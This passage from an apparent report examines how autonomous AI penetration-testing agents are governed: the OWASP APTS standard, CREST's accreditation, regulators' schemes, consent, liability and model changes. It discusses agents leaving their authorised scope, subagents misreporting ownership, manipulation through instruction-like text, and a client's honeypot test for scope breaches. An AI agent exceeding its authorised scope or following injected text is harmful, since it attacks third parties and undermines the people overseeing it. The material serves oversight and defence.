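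The standard's origins are another reason for caution. According to the unsigned post *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?*, every named contributor, technical reviewer and project lead, including the leads Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma, worked for Astra Security, which sells an autonomous testing platform. The post makes at least one mistake, since it calls manipulation resistance the longest domain when two others are longer. But its concern is reasonable, because a company that writes a standard can choose requirements that its own product already meets and that smaller competitors can't afford. The post doesn't show that this happened, and it admits that the drafters may have meant well.

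It also argues that the standard contradicts itself. APTS requires a scope that the agent can't change, yet an L4 platform is supposed to discover new targets and include them. The backup server example suggests a partial answer. The agent can discover any number of machines, but each one is only a candidate until a person approves it as a target. This works well at L2, where someone is watching, but at L4 a candidate might have to wait for the weekly review.

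The alternative is to approve a rule in advance, such as "any machine under the retailer's domain name". The agent then doesn't have to wait, but the rule is only as reliable as its test of ownership, and this one would have put the hosting company's server in scope. An attacker who can add a name to the retailer's domain could even point the agent at a stranger's machine. At L4, a client therefore has to choose between slower discovery and a greater risk of attacking the wrong company.

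Subagents complicate the four levels, which assume that a platform makes its decisions in one place. One subagent might need approval for every step while another completes whole attacks on its own. If the first misreports who owns a machine, the second may attack it, relying on that error. A gateway can prevent this if every subagent's tool calls go through it. Otherwise, the platform's official level doesn't describe how much freedom its agents have.

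Many requirements are also hard to verify. The post's example is a rule requiring platforms to detect text that resembles instructions. The rule doesn't specify how much of this text they must catch or how many false alarms are acceptable, so a platform could miss most attacks and still claim to comply.

### Client data and client consent

Providers still restrict their use of agents. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* reports that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning and listing what a system exposes, but only 9% used autonomous, agent-based testing. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) describes CREST's survey of 62 providers in 19 countries, of which 69% used AI and 85% expected clients to ask about it. "The AI guard rail is me," said one practitioner at a CREST roundtable in Abu Dhabi, summing up the prevailing attitude.

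Providers of threat-led tests are more cautious still. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a CREST study of 26 such providers, which work mainly for financial services. Of these, 81% had gone beyond experiments with AI, most often in reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out testing on its own, though one commercial provider did.

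None of the 11 regulated providers reported allowing autonomous testing, but the sample is small. Even if it were random, the result would be compatible with as many as 24% of all regulated providers allowing it. The providers were also describing their own practice, and nobody reports having checked their logs. Still, if autonomous testing were common in this market, it would be surprising for none of the 11 to allow it.

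In the chart in Pogorelec's article, about 92% of respondents selected sending client information to an external or cloud-hosted AI service as a use that "most clearly" requires the client's explicit approval, and 62% selected autonomous testing actions. The other 38% didn't necessarily think that autonomous actions need no approval. The respondents were testers, and clients may be stricter.

Consent means little unless the client knows what it is agreeing to. CREST's study lists what the client needs to know about the AI service: where it processes and stores data, how long it keeps the data, whether it trains models on them, which subcontractors are involved and who has access. A password found during the test may be in a model provider's records a second later, so the parties have to settle these points before the test begins.

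Kucinic's *How Does Packetlabs Makes its AI Use Clear to Clients?* describes how Packetlabs, a Canadian provider, handles client data and consent. The company keeps AI processing in an agreed region, doesn't use client data to train third parties' models, and does the work manually if no suitable AI service is available in that region. Clients can refuse AI altogether, but Packetlabs then revises the scope and price. These are the company's own promises, though it says they are contractually binding.

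*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* criticises OWASP's APTS for not making platforms disclose where the model runs. The criticism may be too strong, because the standard's supply chain domain covers data handling and disclosure of the underlying model. But clients could know which model a platform uses without knowing which country their data go to.

A client's consent doesn't cover everyone a test affects. The CREST study discusses tests that use cloned voices or synthetic video to deceive employees, who usually can't agree beforehand without spoiling the exercise. It recommends that testers justify such methods, get authorisation and add safeguards in proportion to the possible harm.

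### How approval delays change the result

CREST points out in its study that waiting for human approval can distort what a threat-led test shows about the defenders. Suppose an attack on a bank takes six steps of five minutes each, and the bank's defenders need 45 minutes to notice and shut out an intruder. An agent working without pause finishes in 30 minutes, before they react. If a person takes 15 minutes to approve each step, the same attack would take two hours, and the defenders stop it during the third step. The bank's report would then record that the bank withstood an attack that would have succeeded without the approval delays.

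Delays can also make the defenders look worse, because software that detects sudden bursts of activity may miss an attack spread over two hours. Subtracting the waiting time afterwards doesn't solve either problem, because the defenders kept working while the agent waited.

The study recommends recording such changes in the test's conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. The testers could also approve some kinds of low-risk action in advance, so that only a few dangerous steps cause delays. Some delay may be realistic, because the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 approved the main steps themselves. A test that imitates them should therefore include pauses. The problem is greatest when the imagined attacker is a fully autonomous agent, which is also the kind of attack that regulated providers won't carry out for real.

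In the same study, 86% of the providers that used AI to imitate particular attackers said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic. But they were judging their own work, and the study warns that biases in a model could make different attackers look alike. A bank might then pay for a test of its defences against a specific criminal group and get a generic test instead.

### What regulators' schemes require

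British financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. Under the Bank of England's 2024 guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the bank under test has a small control group that manages the exercise and keeps it secret from other staff. One outside company studies which attackers might target the bank, and another carries out the attack. Both must have CBEST accreditation, which CREST administers.

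The guide doesn't mention AI where it defines these roles, but some of its rules limit what an agent could do. The testing company must agree a risk management process with the bank and run scenarios the bank has approved. An agent that chose its own targets would break this arrangement. The company's main contacts include a manager with a CREST certificate in simulated attacks, so a qualified person has to be involved. The guide also restricts information about the test to people who need it, which is a reason to be careful with outside AI services.

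In September 2026, the accreditation body CREST still listed requirements for AI in threat-led penetration testing as "coming soon" in *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity*.

The EU adopted DORA in 2022, before researchers began to build LLM agents for penetration testing, so its drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of them. TIBER-EU, the European framework for these tests, relies on a control team and on testers the bank can hold to account. A European bank that wants to use an autonomous agent would be wise to get its authority's agreement first. Otherwise, it might pay for a test on live systems and then learn that the test doesn't count.

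### What CREST's accreditation examines

CREST does have rules for ordinary penetration tests. Simpson (2026) announced them on 28 July, when more than 50 members had already started the process. They are two additions to CREST's existing standards. Domain 7, on responsible AI use, is part of the general requirements for all accredited companies and covers governance, oversight and transparency. Annex B, on AI-enabled penetration testing, is optional. CREST says it provides assurance that AI is used "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way".

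CREST emails the full text to people who fill in a form. Kucinic, whose company holds the accreditation, gives the most detailed public account of it. Domain 7 applies whenever AI handles client information, including credentials, screenshots and source code, even if it only summarises them. Annex B has six parts:

- where AI fits into the testing method
- scope and authorisation
- protection of test data
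- control of attack material that AI produces
- validation of findings
- reporting and advice on repairs

Qualified testers must validate the findings and set their severity, and an expert must review every report. According to Kucinic, the annex excludes fully autonomous offensive AI. A company that sells an autonomous service could therefore hold the accreditation for its supervised work, and a buyer might mistakenly assume it also covers the autonomous product.

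Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten companies to receive the accreditation: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. The article appeared in early September, about five weeks after applications opened. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, had wanted to move fast, telling the magazine at the launch that the accreditation would be less meaningful if members needed a few more months to get it.

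Five weeks is enough to examine policies and procedures, but probably not to observe many tests. Kucinic writes that the new rules changed how Packetlabs documents its practices, not how it performs assessments. Packetlabs may already have been careful, or the accreditation may mostly examine paperwork, and a firm with good paperwork can still miss serious flaws.

Unlike with a self-assessed standard, someone other than the provider decides whether to grant the accreditation, and CREST can use its complaints and disciplinary process against a firm that breaks the rules. CREST also credits people from almost 50 companies with contributing to the working group that developed the standards, whereas a single vendor's staff apparently wrote most of APTS, and another's wrote APAS. Most of the contributing companies work in cybersecurity, though, so the industry is still largely writing its own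 rules. One of them, Closed Door Security, was also among the first ten firms to hold the accreditation.

Clients may not learn much about individual testers from a company's accreditation. According to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, a company can be accredited even if none of its staff hold CREST's own qualifications, as long as CREST judges their skills and experience sufficient.

### Who is responsible when an agent leaves its scope

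An agent can't sign a contract or appear in court, so responsibility for what it does falls on people and companies. Participants in CREST's Abu Dhabi roundtable named unclear liability and weak audit trails among the main risks of using AI. The two are connected, because nobody can establish who was at fault without a reliable log.

If the agent had logged in to the backup server without permission and crashed it, the retailer's consent would be no defence against the hosting company, because the retailer could only authorise attacks on what it controlled. The testing company might blame the retailer for an inaccurate list of addresses, the platform's vendor for a faulty gateway, or the model's developer for an agent that ignored its instructions. Any agreement among these companies about who pays may not bind the hosting company, which has signed no contract about the test with any of them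 except perhaps the retailer.

Criminal law fits such cases poorly because it often depends on what a person knew. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, gaining unauthorised access is an offence if the person knows it is unauthorised. A test manager who did not know what the agent was doing may not meet this condition. A manager who saw the agent propose the login and let it continue has a much weaker defence, as does one who switched off the gateway to get better results.

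Contracts can settle part of the liability question beforehand. The Cloud Security Alliance advises that the main service agreement and the insurance policies must explicitly cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions. Otherwise, an insurer could argue that a policy covering staff errors doesn't apply to an agent. DORA requires external testers to carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, but a bank should check that the policy extends to agents.

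Naming one responsible person also helps. Britain's CHECK scheme already does this, and CREST's annex does it by keeping qualified testers accountable. Holding one person responsible becomes harder to justify as the system's autonomy increases. A team leader who approves each risky action can fairly answer for it, but at L4 the leader might have to answer for a week of attacks that nobody had looked at.

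### When the provider changes the model

A provider may replace the model behind its agent several times a year, sometimes because the old one is no longer available. The gateway and firewall stay the same, which is a good reason to enforce the rules there. But a more capable model might find a flaw in these controls that the old one missed, so the provider has to test them again.

Tier 2 of APTS requires platforms to track changes to their models, retest their safety controls after updates and notify customers of updates that affect behaviour. A Tier 1 platform can switch models without doing any of this. APAS is stricter, since a new model invalidates a claim until an evaluator attests the claim again.

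CREST checks accredited providers on a fixed schedule. Synack (2026), CREST-accredited for penetration testing since 2019, says it must renew every year and undergo a full audit every three years. If the AI annex follows the same cycle, a provider that changes its model every four months would use nine models between full audits. This matters less if people supervise every step, as the annex requires, but they would still be supervising an agent whose behaviour they don't know.

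A few trial runs won't show how often a new model tries to leave its scope. If it does so in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that 20 trial runs will include no attempt. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a provider would need about 300 runs without an attempt, and the result would apply only to the kind of task tested.

A client can check some of this itself by setting up a machine it owns just outside the authorised scope and leaving the address and a working password where the agent will find them. If the agent asks for permission, the system is working as intended. If the firewall records a blocked attempt, the agent ignored its scope but the controls held. If the login succeeds, the controls failed, but nobody else is harmed because the client owns the machine.

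### Three schemes compared

| | APTS | APAS | CREST's AI accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether a platform can stay in scope, stop and keep records | Whether the evidence supports a claim about a test | How a testing company governs its use of AI |
| Who decides | Anyone, including the vendor | An independent evaluator | CREST |
| Status in late 2026 | Version 0.1.0 | No certificates available | Ten companies in the first group |
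| Fully autonomous testing | Allowed at L4 | Can be rated | Excluded, according to Kucinic |
| After a change of model | Retest and notify customers (Tier 2 and above) | Claim lapses until an evaluator attests it again | Yearly renewal, full audit every three years |
| What it leaves out | Outside verification, thresholds for detecting manipulation | Whether the system is safe to run | Any published measure of accuracy, autonomous attacks |

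A good result under one scheme is little evidence of how a company or platform would do under the others. A company could hold CREST's accreditation and use a platform that nobody has assessed against APTS, and a platform that never leaves its scope could still miss most of the flaws inside it. CREST can discipline its members, but OWASP has no power over a vendor that makes a false claim. A client can make up for this by writing individual requirements into its contract. OWASP provides reference numbers that include the version, such as APTS-v0.1.0-SC-009 for the kill switch, so that a later edition of the standard doesn't change what the vendor promised.
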